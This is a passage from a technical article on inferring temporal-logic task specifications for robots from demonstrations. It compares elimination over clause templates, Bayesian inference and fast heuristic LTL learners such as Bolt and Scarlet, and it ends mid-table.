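Rules of this length already occur in experiments. Jackermeier and colleagues test agents on sequences of up to 32 subtasks, which take 95 nodes. The agents move along a conveyor belt that passes most of their goals in the right order. Agents that take the whole formula into account generally succeed even with 32 subtasks. In a harder version, where the agents have to find the goals themselves, success falls sharply as the sequence gets longer.

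A formula can cover several subtasks without listing each one. "Whenever there is a dirty plate, the sink is eventually empty" has five nodes and covers any number of plates. A single proposition such as "the table is set" can also stand for a dozen actions, if the robot can tell when it is true. The rule grows with the number of things it has to name separately, which depends on the available propositions.

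### Whole tasks

The pattern surveys mostly count requirements one at a time, but a robot usually has to satisfy several at once. Menghi and colleagues examined 11 Spectra applications, which have between 1 and 159 plain-language requirements each, with a median of 29. If each requirement becomes a clause of four or five nodes, joining 29 of them with "and" gives a formula of 144 to 173 nodes. The largest application would need roughly 800 to 950 nodes.

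Engineers developed these applications to control robots, but a person who shows a robot how to serve tea is unlikely to have 159 conditions in mind. Menghi and colleagues also describe five service tasks that they defined with Bosch and PAL Robotics, such as delivering coffee in a university building and checking a shop for intruders at night. Each task combines two to four patterns, which is close to the number of clauses in the tea rule, three.

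But a formula built from a few patterns can still be long. In the catalogue, the formula for patrolling two places in strict order has 29 nodes, and the formula for four places has at least 63. In one of the five tasks, a supermarket robot patrols four locations in order and helps a person restock water at the last one. This task needs only two patterns, but its LTL formula has more than 50 nodes.

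### Are the rules short because the tools are weak?

People may write short formulas because they want simple things, or because longer formulas are hard to write and their tools cannot handle them. We cannot fully separate these explanations using the surveys. Dwyer and colleagues asked in 1998 for requirements that existing tools might be able to verify, according to the property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*. A requirement that nobody could formalise, or that the tools could not handle, was therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

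The survey contains a rough test of this effect. Dwyer and colleagues, with their collaborators and students, wrote 304 of the 555 requirements, 165 before they developed the patterns and 139 afterwards. Only 5% of the earlier requirements applied to part of a run, compared with 33% of the later ones. Requirements about chains of several events appeared only in the later group. The samples are small and the systems may have differed, but people seem to have written more complicated requirements once they had templates to copy.

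The comparison also suggests that the effect on a single clause is likely to be limited. Two thirds of the later requirements still applied to the whole run, and restricting a clause to part of a run does not make it extremely long. For example, "no b before a, between q and r" has 12 nodes in Dwyer and colleagues' template. The later group slightly inflates the 92% figure, because all 139 of its requirements fitted a pattern. Without them, the share is 372 of 416, or 89%.

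Benchmarks are open to the same objection. English and colleagues built a dataset of about 22,000 pairs, with more than 17,000 different formulas, by filling in 43 templates. The formulas differ almost entirely in their propositions, and their lengths reflect what the designers chose to include. Benchmark designers also have reason to avoid tasks that no method can solve. When Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents with more propositions but kept the test tasks the same, nearly every method got worse, and two had lost most of their success by 11 propositions. Learners that infer formulas from traces also have limits. According to Bathie and colleagues, Raha and colleagues' learner, Scarlet, is unreliable for formulas with more than 15 nodes.

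Everyday instructions to robots are shorter still, but they probably leave out much of the rule. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited the commands used to train robots that act on camera images and language. One large dataset has over 3.7 million commands, but only 577 of them are distinct, and these use just 49 different words. A typical command in another dataset is to pick up a carrot and put it in a pot. Across all the datasets studied, fewer than 1% of commands contain a negation, and conditions with "if" are similarly rare.

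A clause like "never spill" would therefore hardly ever appear in this data, but its absence is poor evidence that people don't mind spills. Many of the datasets record demonstrations of simple movements, with the command added as a label, and a person asking for tea would normally assume that the robot should not spill any. A robot that infers its rule from good and bad examples also has to recover such unspoken conditions, so the rule it needs may be much longer than the instruction.

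All these selection effects make the recorded rules shorter than the rules people would want if length were no obstacle. Even so, there is strong evidence that single clauses are short. Most have five nodes or fewer, the surveys of software and robots agree, and even clauses with a restricted scope often have about a dozen nodes. Treating human task rules as small formulas is therefore a good approximation for one clause at a time. For whole tasks, it holds only when there are few clauses and few separate subtasks, as in the tea rule. Ten subtasks in order take 29 nodes, and a typical robot application in Spectra would take well over 100. Exhaustive search is far too slow to find such a rule as one minimal formula, so it is feasible only if the learner can infer the clauses separately.

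## Can a long task be learned as many short rules?

A learner can infer the clauses of a rule one at a time if it knows their possible templates in advance. Suppose every clause fits one of three templates: "always not a" (G not-a), "eventually a" (F a) or "no b before a" (not-b U a). With ten subtasks, there are ten "always not a" clauses, ten "eventually a" clauses and 90 "no b before a" clauses, one for each ordered pair. This makes only 110 possible clauses, so the learner can check them all.

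### Learning by elimination

The method lists every instance, deletes each one that is false for some positive trace, and joins the rest with "and". The list has 12 instances for the three propositions of the tea task (tray t, pouring p, spilling s). The acceptable traces were {t}{p} and {}{t}{p}.

| Template | True of both acceptable traces | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Always not a | G not-s | G not-t, G not-p |
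| Eventually a | F t, F p | F s |
| No b before a | not-p U t, not-s U t, not-s U p | not-t U p, not-t U s, not-p U s |

Six clauses remain. Three of them (not-p U t, F p and G not-s) make up the tea rule, and the other three follow from these. F t follows from not-p U t, and a robot that never spills cannot spill before the tray arrives or before it pours. The six clauses have 24 nodes but mean the same as the 11-node tea rule. The learner has found this rule from two acceptable traces, without using the unacceptable ones. A search for the smallest formula does worse on this sample, even with all four traces. It returns a three-node formula such as F G p, which requires only that the robot is pouring at the last step.

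Checking the clauses is fast. The learner reads each trace once and records the first step at which each proposition holds. "F a" is true if there is such a step for a, and "G not-a" is true if there is none. "Not-b U a" is true if a happens and b does not happen before it. For 200 traces of 50 steps, a computer can check all 110 instances in well under a second, whereas an exhaustive search for an 11-node formula would take about four hours.

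The length of the rule hardly matters any more. If a person always does ten subtasks in the same order, ten "eventually" clauses and 45 ordering clauses remain. Most of these follow from the others, and dropping them leaves nine ordering clauses and one "eventually" clause. Together, these form the 47-node rule for doing ten subtasks in order, with none before its predecessor. No exhaustive search could reach a formula of that size.

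This method is a special case of an algorithm in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The algorithm learns rules that join conditions with "and", where each condition is an "or" of at most k simple facts or their negations. For t facts, there are fewer than (2t)^(k+1) such conditions. The algorithm starts with all of them and deletes any that are false in a positive example. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed k and needs no negative examples. In the method here, the simple facts are template instances and k is 1.

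If the person's rule consists of template instances, no acceptable trace breaks any of its clauses, so none are eliminated. The learned rule then contains the person's rule, possibly with extra clauses, so it never accepts a trace the person would reject, but it may reject some the person would accept. It is also the strongest rule the templates can express that holds for every positive trace.

Negative traces are still useful for testing the templates. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, uses a similar algorithm for objects with attributes such as colour and size. The algorithm checks whether the finished conjunction accepts any negative example. If the conjunction accepts one, no conjunction of this kind fits the sample, and the learner needs a richer language.

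### Where the hardness comes back

A rule with 55 clauses is tedious to read, so the learner might look for the fewest surviving clauses that together reject every negative trace. This problem is NP-hard because it is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the negative traces, and each clause corresponds to the set of traces it rejects. Haussler proved that the two problems are equivalent for conjunctions of attributes.

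For the temporal templates, the hitting set puzzle with {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4} gives a short proof. Each set becomes a one-step negative trace in which proposition i holds if the set contains i, and the only positive trace is a single empty step. The clauses consistent with the positive trace are "never 1", "never 2", "never 3" and "never 4". "Never 1" rejects the traces for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4}, and "never 4" rejects those for {2, 4} and {1, 4}. Finding the fewest clauses that reject every negative trace is therefore the same as finding the smallest hitting set, and the same construction works for any hitting set puzzle.

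For rules built from templates, finding a consistent rule is easy, but finding the shortest one is hard, though often manageable. A greedy learner repeatedly adds the clause that rejects the most remaining negative traces. According to Haussler, if p clauses are enough to reject m negative traces, this learner needs at most about p ln m + 1 clauses, which is at most 14 when p is 3 and m is 100. An exact search is also feasible when the shortest rule has very few clauses. With 110 instances, there are about 216,000 sets of three and 122 million sets of five, but about 47 trillion sets of ten.

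More seriously, the shortest list can leave out clauses the person cares about. In the tea sample, the single clause "not-p U t" rejects both unacceptable traces, so a learner that minimises the number of clauses drops "never spill". To keep "never spill", someone would have to show the robot a spill. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, object that asking people to demonstrate spills or collisions can be unsafe. Removing only redundant clauses avoids this problem because it shortens the rule without changing its meaning.

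### Clauses that survive by accident

Keeping every surviving clause also has a drawback, because some of them may be false. Suppose the person does not care which of two subtasks comes first and picks the order at random each time. The probability that n demonstrations all show the same order, so that a false ordering clause survives, is 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^-(n-1). Ten subtasks that can be done in any order form 45 pairs, so the expected number of false ordering clauses is 45 × 2^-(n-1). This is about 2.8 after five demonstrations and 0.09 after ten.

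But people have habits, and if the person does each pair in the usual order 90% of the time, the probability of agreement is 0.9^n + 0.1^n, which falls much more slowly.

| Demonstrations | False ordering clauses, random order | False ordering clauses, 90% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 5.5 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.2 |

With the 90% habit, it takes about 60 demonstrations to get as few false clauses as random ordering gives after ten. If the person never varies the order, more demonstrations won't help.

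Valiant proved a guarantee that seems to avoid this problem. Whenever a new demonstration contradicts the current rule, the learner deletes at least one clause, which can happen at most 110 times. About 4,500 demonstrations are therefore always enough to be 95% confident that the rule will reject at most 5% of further demonstrations. This holds whatever the person's habits are, but only if the further demonstrations come from someone with the same habits. A rule that wrongly requires the fork before the spoon will nearly always be right about a person who places the fork first. It fails when the robot has a reason to place the spoon first, for example because the forks are still in the dishwasher. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) describes the same problem in factories, where a robot with a fixed sequence waits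 for missing materials even though it could start on another part of the product.

Elimination can also permanently delete a true clause because of a single faulty trace. If slips or sensor errors make a true clause appear broken in 2% of demonstrations, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 demonstrations. Collecting more demonstrations therefore removes true clauses as well as false ones.

Fahim and colleagues propose a way to handle recording errors, though their learner searches for a whole formula rather than separate clauses. They group each recorded trace with all traces that differ from it in at most k facts, and require the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. With k = 1, one false reading of "spill" no longer rules out "never spill". But the groups grow quickly with k. For a trace of 50 steps with ten propositions, the group has 501 traces when k = 1 and 125,251 when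 k = 2.

### Weighing the evidence for each rule

A learner can also treat a violation as evidence against a clause without deleting the clause. In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced such a learner in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. It gives every possible rule a prior probability, updates these probabilities using the demonstrations, and returns a distribution over rules instead of a single formula. Tumova and colleagues cite this paper as one of their two examples of learning LTL from demonstrations.

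The rules consist of three kinds of clauses:

| Meaning | Formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition c always holds | G c | 2 |
| If subtask v is needed, do it eventually | need-v implies F v | 4 |
| If subtask v is needed, do not do w before v | need-v implies (not-w U v) | 6 |

The "need" propositions are fixed at the start of the task. For instance, a table needs a dessert spoon only if there is a dessert.

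Each possible "always" or "eventually" clause is in the rule with prior probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the orderings. The single-chain prior puts all subtasks in one sequence, with every sequence equally likely. The several-chains prior shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3, and subtasks in different chains can come in any order relative to one another. The tree prior arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything below it but there is no required order between its branches.

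The likelihood favours rules with more clauses. A rule with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole rule true. If all combinations were equally likely, a demonstration would satisfy the rule by accident with probability 1 in 2^N. A demonstration that satisfies the rule therefore favours it by a factor of 2^N, and each extra clause doubles this factor. After ten demonstrations that all satisfy an extra clause, the longer rule has gained a factor of 1,024, which is usually enough to outweigh a lower prior. Shah and colleagues set the penalty for violations so that one demonstration that breaks a rule cancels four that satisfy it.

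They first tested the learner on a simulated agent that had to visit certain points on a plane and avoid five threats, whose positions changed with each demonstration. In one scenario, the agent visited four points in a fixed order. The likelihood that counts clauses did better than the one that ignores their number, and the latter favoured simple, uninformative rules. In another scenario, the agent had to visit three of the five points in a fixed order but could visit the other two at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct rule was among the five most probable under both the several-chains prior and the tree prior.

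The journal version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), adds a scenario in which five points can be visited in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the most probable rule was the correct one. This fits the chance calculation, because five free points form ten pairs. If the agent chose its order at random, strict elimination would leave on average about 0.6 false orderings after five demonstrations but only 0.02 after ten.

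The learner was slow because it sampled 10,000 complete rules rather than checking clauses one by one. It took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. But an older learner that searched through formulas in order of length took 33 minutes with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours with five clauses. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the older learner also had to find numerical thresholds.

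### Setting a dinner table

In the most realistic test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces: a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The correct rule was to keep the wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

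The rule has 12 clauses when written with these templates: one "always" clause of two nodes, eight "eventually" clauses of four nodes each, and three orderings of six nodes each. The third ordering, large plate before bowl, matters when the meal requires no small plate. The 11 "and"s that join the clauses bring the total to 2 + 32 + 18 + 11 = 63 nodes. Yet the templates and the several-chains prior allow only about 200 million rules for this task, fewer than the 1.3 billion formulas of 11 nodes over three propositions. Knowing the clauses' shapes therefore makes this 63-node rule easier to search for than an arbitrary 11-node formula.

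With the several-chains prior, the correct rule was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations that Shah and colleagues tried. With the tree prior, which favours longer chains, the learner added false orderings. Even after all 71 demonstrations, its most probable rule required the fork before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke this clause. Some of the other 67 may have satisfied it trivially, because not every meal required both pieces. Strict elimination would have deleted the clause at the first violation. This learner tolerates occasional violations so that it doesn't discard a true clause when someone slips, but as a result it can also keep false clauses that people rarely break.

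Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and the correct rules for both the simulated agent and the table. They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of clauses that two rules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The rule with the extra fork clause shares 12 of 13 clauses with the correct one, so it scores 92%. A rule that left out the centrepiece clause would share 11 of 12 and also score 92%, although it would let the robot knock over the flowers. A score above 90% therefore shows that the learner recovered most of a long rule, but not that a robot could safely follow the inferred rule.

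The journal version also applies the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert judged whether each exercise achieved air superiority, destroyed a target in time, and kept friendly losses to at most 25%. Performance on each criterion was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. With the several-chains prior, the learner scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three criteria, in that order. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.83.

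When the training data contained only successful runs, the transformer classified every new run as a success. The rule learner still detected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures, so it can learn something from positive examples alone. But its rules contained accidental clauses. For example, the rule for limiting losses also required the friendly side to release its weapons, because it usually did so in successful runs.

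### What the templates leave out

The three templates cannot express every task rule, even when someone has listed the right propositions. For example, they cannot express nested conditions such as "after any spill, wipe the table before pouring again". Even "whenever a happens, b happens then or later", the most common pattern in Dwyer and colleagues' survey, fits none of the three. Adding that pattern as a template gives 90 more instances for ten propositions, and adding a template with three blanks gives 720. The running time stays polynomial as long as the number of blanks is fixed, but every new template creates more clauses that can survive by accident.

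Rules that allow alternatives take many more demonstrations to learn. Suppose the robot may either place the tray and pour tea or place a cup and pour coffee. This rule has the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", which is equivalent to the four clauses "A or C", "A or D", "B or C" and "B or D" joined by "and". Valiant's algorithm can learn such clauses with k = 2. The 110 instances form only 5,995 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. But 2,520 of these pairs have the form "a before b, or c before d", with four different subtasks. If all ten subtasks can be done in any order and the person orders them at random, each demonstration satisfies such a clause with probability 3/4. After ten demonstrations, an average of about 142 of these false clauses still fit every demonstration, compared with 0.09 false clauses about a single ordering. It takes about 40 demonstrations to bring the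 average below 0.1.

Baert and colleagues represent alternatives with an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows, instead of a formula. Each state is the set of subgoals completed so far, and each arrow is a subgoal that was completed next in at least one demonstration. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, their method inferred all six valid orders. They tested it on tasks with up to 12 subgoals, while another method, based on a SAT solver, ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals.

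An automaton of this kind can express "do a or c before b", which no conjunction of simple orderings can, but it needs more data when the subgoals can be done in any order. With ten such subgoals, there are 1,260 ways to go from five completed subgoals to six, and each demonstration shows only one. The method therefore needs at least 1,260 demonstrations before it allows every order, whereas ten demonstrations are usually enough to eliminate the 90 false ordering clauses.

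Each counting limit also needs its own template, so a rule that allows at most two arrivals needs a different template from one that allows at most three. Ordering clauses constrain only the first time something happens. Once the tray has arrived, "not-p U t" permits anything, so it cannot express "fetch a clean cup before each pouring".

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) does not use fixed templates. It repeatedly varies and recombines candidate formulas with a genetic algorithm, and trains an agent to do the task under the formulas this produces. It outperformed earlier methods on four simulated tasks, and the researchers transferred it to a real robot that inserts pegs into holes. But without templates, the learner again has to search an enormous space of formulas, and a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best one.

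No template helps if the relevant proposition is missing. If the robot does not record whether the cup is upright, it cannot learn to keep it upright. Shah and colleagues assume that someone has supplied all the propositions. Baert and colleagues find subgoals by grouping states that occur often in the demonstrations, but a person still has to choose which features to group. Chou and colleagues infer the regions of space that the propositions refer to, together with the formula. They assume that demonstrators act nearly optimally, so they treat a detour as a sign of a constraint. This assumption can also help the learner avoid inferring false orderings, because a person who visits the nearest place first may only be saving time. The learner needs a model of how the robot can move and the general form of the demonstrators' cost function, but it can infer unknown details of that function along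 with the formula. Chou and colleagues also return to looking for the shortest consistent formula.

Asking the person is a more direct way to remove an accidental clause. Roy and Huang's learner shows the user a trace on which two candidate rules disagree and asks whether it is acceptable. For the dinner table, asking about a single trace with the spoon before the fork and everything else in order would have settled whether that order is acceptable, which 71 demonstrations did not. Users can also supply a clause. In Roy and Huang's delivery example, the user says that an object should be delivered after a pickup, and the learner turns this into "G(pickup implies F deliver)". The full rule also forbids a second pickup before the delivery, and the learner then finds it after 16 labelled traces instead of 20.

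## What do the fast learners return, and how often is it wrong?

Learning clauses by elimination works only if the possible templates are known. Otherwise, the learner has to search all of LTL, and exact search becomes impractical once formulas are a little larger than ten nodes. Heuristic learners can handle larger formulas because they don't guarantee finding the smallest one.

### Enumerate small formulas, then combine them

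Bolt, the learner that Bathie and colleagues introduced in 2025, begins by listing all formulas of up to eight nodes. For each formula, it stores a table with one bit for every step of every trace, showing whether the formula is true of the trace from that step on. Two formulas with the same table are interchangeable on this sample, so Bolt keeps only one of them. If it finds a consistent formula at this stage, that formula is minimal, because Bolt has already tried all the smaller ones.

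If it finds none, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and joins the stored formulas only with "and" and "or". From then on, only a formula's truth value at the first step of each trace matters, so many stored formulas become duplicates. Removing these reduced the number of stored formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average in a test on 780 tasks. Bolt also discards many formulas that are no smaller than another formula and correctly classify no trace that the other one gets wrong. There are still too many combinations to try them all, so Bolt uses beam search. For each size, it keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly and builds larger ones from these.

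If this fails up to size 70, Bolt divides the positive traces at random into two halves. For each half, it finds a formula that separates those traces from the negative ones, then joins the two formulas with "or". If there are more negative traces than positive ones, it divides the negative traces instead and joins the formulas with "and". It can keep splitting until only one positive and one negative trace remain. If the stored formulas can tell every such pair apart, Bolt eventually finds a consistent formula, but it may be much larger than the smallest one.

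Scarlet, the older learner by Raha and colleagues, starts from formulas that list conditions in the order they must occur. For example, F(tray and F X X pour) requires the robot to place the tray and then pour at least two steps later. Scarlet joins the most promising formulas with "and" and "or", and scores each by the number of traces it classifies correctly, divided by the square root of its size plus one. It can output a consistent formula as soon as it finds one, then keep looking for a smaller one. It does not use "until", so it cannot return the first clause of the tea rule, not-p U t.

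In *LTL learning on GPUs*, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) moved the enumeration to a graphics processor, which evaluates many formulas in parallel. Their learner compresses each formula's table to 126 bits, so it sometimes wrongly discards a new formula as a duplicate. It also splits any sample of more than 64 traces. Either shortcut can make it miss the smallest formula.

Neider and Gavran had already combined small formulas in 2018. Alongside their exact learner, they presented a second one that arranges the formulas in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a trace. Raha and colleagues also tried decision trees for combining formulas, but found that the greedy method was faster and that the trees produced formulas far too large to explain anything.

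### How fast they are, and how close to the smallest

Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet on 15,595 tasks from ten families, with a limit of 60 seconds per task. For most families, they wrote or generated a formula, converted it to an automaton, and sampled traces that the automaton accepts or rejects. Each trace has 16, 32 or 64 steps, and each sample contains 5, 20 or 100 traces of each kind.

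| Family | Rule behind the traces | Tasks | Solved by Bolt | Solved by Scarlet | Size ratio, Bolt | Size ratio, Scarlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | Common patterns | 81 | 81 | 74 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Ordered sequence | a U (b U (c …)) | 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,188 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Subword | F(a and X F(b and …)) | 1,256 | 1,182 | 532 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| Subset | F a and F b and … | 1,800 | 1,082 | 1,304 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
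| Hamming | None | 500 | 304 | 3 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| Counters and Nim | Counting, and the game of Nim | 127 | 51 | 47 | 1.00–1.05 | 1.09–1.40 |
| Random conjunctions | Formulas joined by "and" | 8,172 | 8,074 | 7,549 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Random combinations | Patterns joined by "and" and "or" | 1,499 | 1,440 | 771 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| All | | 15,595 | 14,374 | 11,468 | 1.01 | 1.15 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet 74%. More than half of the tasks are random conjunctions, which are easy for both learners. Without them, Bolt solved 85% and Scarlet 53%. Bolt took 2.05 seconds on average for the tasks it solved and was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on 70% of the benchmarks. It solved all 81 common-pattern tasks in an average time that rounds to 0.00 seconds.

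The subset family corresponds to the simplest kind of household rule, which is to do several things in any order. These tasks account for 718 of Bolt's 1,221 failures. The rules themselves are not hard to find, since the GPU learner solved 1,174 of the 1,200 subset tasks with traces shorter than 64 steps, while Bolt solved only 710. Elimination with the template "eventually a" would find every clause of such a rule almost immediately.

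Exact learners can be slow even on the common patterns. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) timed two of them on 485 problems built from such patterns. With each timeout counted as the full 180 seconds, the average was 97 seconds for Flie, which Neider and Gavran developed, and 67 seconds for ATLAS, which Zhang and colleagues developed. Some of these samples are much larger than those in the Bolt study, and the machines differ. But the times in the two studies differ by several orders of magnitude on such short rules, which suggests that the method matters more than the hardness of the problem.

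The size ratio in the table is the size of the returned formula divided by the size of the shortest formula found in any run of Bolt, Scarlet or the GPU learner. A formula of 23 nodes has a ratio of 1.15 if the shortest one found has 20. That shortest formula may not be the true minimum, and if only one run solves a task, its ratio is 1 however long its formula is. The averages also leave out the tasks that a learner did not solve. Bolt's average of 1.01 therefore shows that the other learners rarely found anything shorter, but it does not show that Bolt's formulas are nearly minimal.

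Valizadeh and colleagues compared the GPU learner's formulas with the smallest possible ones. They took a few short random traces, found a smallest consistent formula by exhaustive search, and added longer traces labelled according to that formula. The formula is still a smallest one for the enlarged sample, because no smaller formula fits the original traces. With the better of two compression methods, the learner's formulas were on average at most 1.9% larger than the minimum. The samples had up to 64 traces, so the test measured the loss from compression but not the loss from splitting. With 24 or more traces, between a quarter and two fifths of the runs ran out of memory.

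Splitting can increase formula length much more. In the Hamming tasks, each sample has one positive trace and negative traces that differ from it in only one or two places. The GPU learner solved nearly all of the Hamming tasks that Valizadeh and colleagues tried, but some of its formulas were about 3.5 times as long as one that just spells out the positive trace.

### What long traces cost

The time to check a formula grows in proportion to the length of the traces, but memory can run out first. With 200 traces of 64 steps, each formula's table in Bolt's first stage takes 12,800 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes, so a million different formulas take 1.6 gigabytes. If the robot spends a long time looking for the tray and the traces grow to 2,000 steps, the same formulas take 50 gigabytes. Two formulas are also less likely to have identical tables when traces are longer, so Bolt can discard fewer of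 them. In the second stage, each formula needs only one bit per trace, so the million formulas fit in 25 megabytes however long the traces are.

The GPU learner stores each trace in 63 bits, so it cannot take traces of 64 steps or more, and Bathie and colleagues had to leave 4,557 of their tasks out of the comparison with it. It solved 99% of the remaining 11,038 tasks, and Bolt solved 93%. But the GPU learner can handle very large numbers of short traces. Valizadeh and colleagues gave it about 131,000 positive traces and as many negative ones, and it returned a formula of 19 nodes in 30 seconds. Scarlet ran out of memory on samples of the same kind with about 130 positive and 130 negative traces.

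A household robot is more likely to have the opposite kind of data, a few dozen demonstrations that are each thousands of steps long. These traces would be much shorter if a new step started only when some proposition changed.

### Fast, short and wrong

The Bolt study measures only time and formula size, neither of which shows whether the returned formula is the rule that generated the traces.

For some tasks, the design of Bolt rules out returning that formula. The subword rule for three subtasks, F(a and X F(b and X F c)), has ten nodes and F as its outermost operator. Bolt adds temporal operators only up to eight nodes, so it cannot build this formula or any longer one in the family. It can only return a smaller formula, or several joined by "and" and "or", that happens to fit the sample. One such combination requires a before b and b before c:

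F(a and X F b) and F(b and X F c).

The trace {b}{c}{a}{b} satisfies this formula, although a, b and c never occur in that order. Bolt's size ratio of 1.01 for the family would not reveal such an error. The Hamming tasks have no generating rule to recover.

A fast learner can return a wrong formula because its search missed a smaller one that is also consistent with the sample. It can also be wrong because the sample has too few examples. In that case even the smallest consistent formula differs from the intended rule, so an exact learner makes the same mistake.

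The four tea traces, in which t means placing the tray and p means pouring, are a small sample. An exact learner can return F G p ("pouring at the last step") for them, which has three nodes. The intended ordering clause, not-p U t, has four, so a learner that returned it would get a size ratio of 1.33, which is worse than Scarlet's average. F G p would get a perfect ratio of 1.

Now suppose the person adds one more trace of each kind, shown in the last row below, so that the robot does not always stop as soon as it has finished:

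| Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|
| {t}{p} | {p}{t} |
| {}{t}{p} | {}{p}{t} |
| {t}{p}{} | {p}{t}{} |

F G p no longer fits, because the last acceptable trace ends with an idle step. Among formulas about the tray and the pouring that use only "not", "and", "or" and the four temporal operators, not-p U t is the only one with four or fewer nodes that fits. An exact learner would therefore return the right clause.

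A learner that splits this sample can still get it wrong. Suppose it puts {t}{p} and {t}{p}{} in one group and {}{t}{p} in the other. The formula t separates the first group from all three unacceptable traces, because only these two traces begin with the tray. For the second group, X X p is enough, because only {}{t}{p} has pouring at the third step. Joined with "or", they give

t or X X p.

This formula has five nodes, one more than the right clause, and combines two coincidental patterns. It accepts {}{}{p}{t}, where the robot pours before the tray arrives, and rejects {}{}{t}{p}, where the robot waits briefly and then does everything correctly.

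No real learner would split six traces, but the GPU learner splits every sample of more than 64. More examples can therefore correct the error caused by a thin sample, because they rule out wrong short formulas, but introduce the error caused by a poor search, because they force the learner to work on parts of the sample separately. A user can detect a poor search by running a better one and finding a smaller consistent formula. To detect a thin sample, the user needs new traces or some other knowledge of the intended rule.

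### Studies that check the answer

Few comparisons of trace learners check the returned formula against a known rule. Valizadeh and colleagues list "lack of ground-truth" as a difficulty in their evaluation, but they mean that the smallest possible formula size is unknown. A check against the known rule would be easy to add for most of the Bolt tasks. Bathie and colleagues already convert the generating formulas to automata, and comparing two automata shows whether the formulas agree on every trace.

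Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a check for exact learners. They prepared 138 problems, each with a set of expected formulas, and let Flie list consistent formulas until it reached an expected one or 180 seconds had passed. They also tested LTLSketcher, which fills in a template the user supplies, and counted only its first answer. ATLAS lets the user add constraints, such as which propositions the formula should contain.

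| Problems | Number | Flie | LTLSketcher | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes sharing a resource | 30 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Voting machine | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Robot arm with an extra goal | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Relaxing a safety rule | 78 | 30 | 11 | 53 |
| All | 138 | 35 | 13 | 113 |

Flie reached an expected formula in 25% of the problems. Its first answer was right in at most 25%, since it could go through many wrong formulas before reaching an expected one. ATLAS did much better, partly because its constraints already contained some of the answer.

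The 25% is not a clean measure of how often an exact learner is wrong, because a failure can mean that Flie was too slow to reach the expected formula. The scoring may also have rejected some correct answers. In one problem type, the expected formula is G(a implies ((b and c) or b)), which means the same as the shorter G(a implies b). A learner that looks for small formulas would find the shorter one first, and it is unclear whether it would have been scored as correct.

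The robot arm problems are closest to household tasks. The intended rule, a nine-node formula, is to reach the green region, avoid the red one and reach the blue one. Zhang and colleagues produced the negative traces by negating part of the rule. If all the negative traces in a problem miss the blue region, "F blue" alone separates them from the positive traces, and an exact learner need not include red or green. The samples had only 4 to 16 traces, and Flie found the full rule in one of 20 problems.

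Two smaller examples by Zhang and colleagues clearly involve sparse samples. In the first, a robot should not get stuck in a dangerous region R. The positive trace visits A and then stays in B, and the negative trace starts in B and then stays in R. They suggest that a learner might return "A and X G B", but "A" alone separates the two traces, so an exact learner would return a rule that the robot must start in region A. In the second, Flie receives a run of a program with two processes and can return a formula meaning that one of them begins at its first instruction. More runs would not help, because every run begins there.

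Roy and Huang check exact equivalence to the known rule, but their learner can request labels for further traces. It starts from a smallest formula that fits ten random traces. When it kept requesting labels until no rival formula was left, it found the right rule in all 180 runs with the default settings. The rules had two to seven nodes, counting a negated proposition as one, and the learner was given the maximum size to within one node. In all 40 runs on rules of six or seven nodes over three propositions, the learner needed at least three labels beyond the first ten, and it used about 20 in total on average. Roy and Huang do not report how often the first formula was already right.

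This exact search was fast for short rules, taking about eight seconds for those with seven nodes. One run that allowed formulas of up to nine nodes generated 31.4 million candidates, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

Roy and Huang's experiments also show how misleading accuracy on unseen traces can be. In another version, the learner stopped once comparisons with three rivals produced no new question. It ended with a wrong rule in 44 of 400 runs where traces could be any sequence of events, and in 135 of 320 runs where traces had to be possible in a simulated environment, such as an office or a taxi service. Roy and Huang then tested each final rule on random traces.

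| Setting | Wrong rules | Detected within 60 tests | Detected within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
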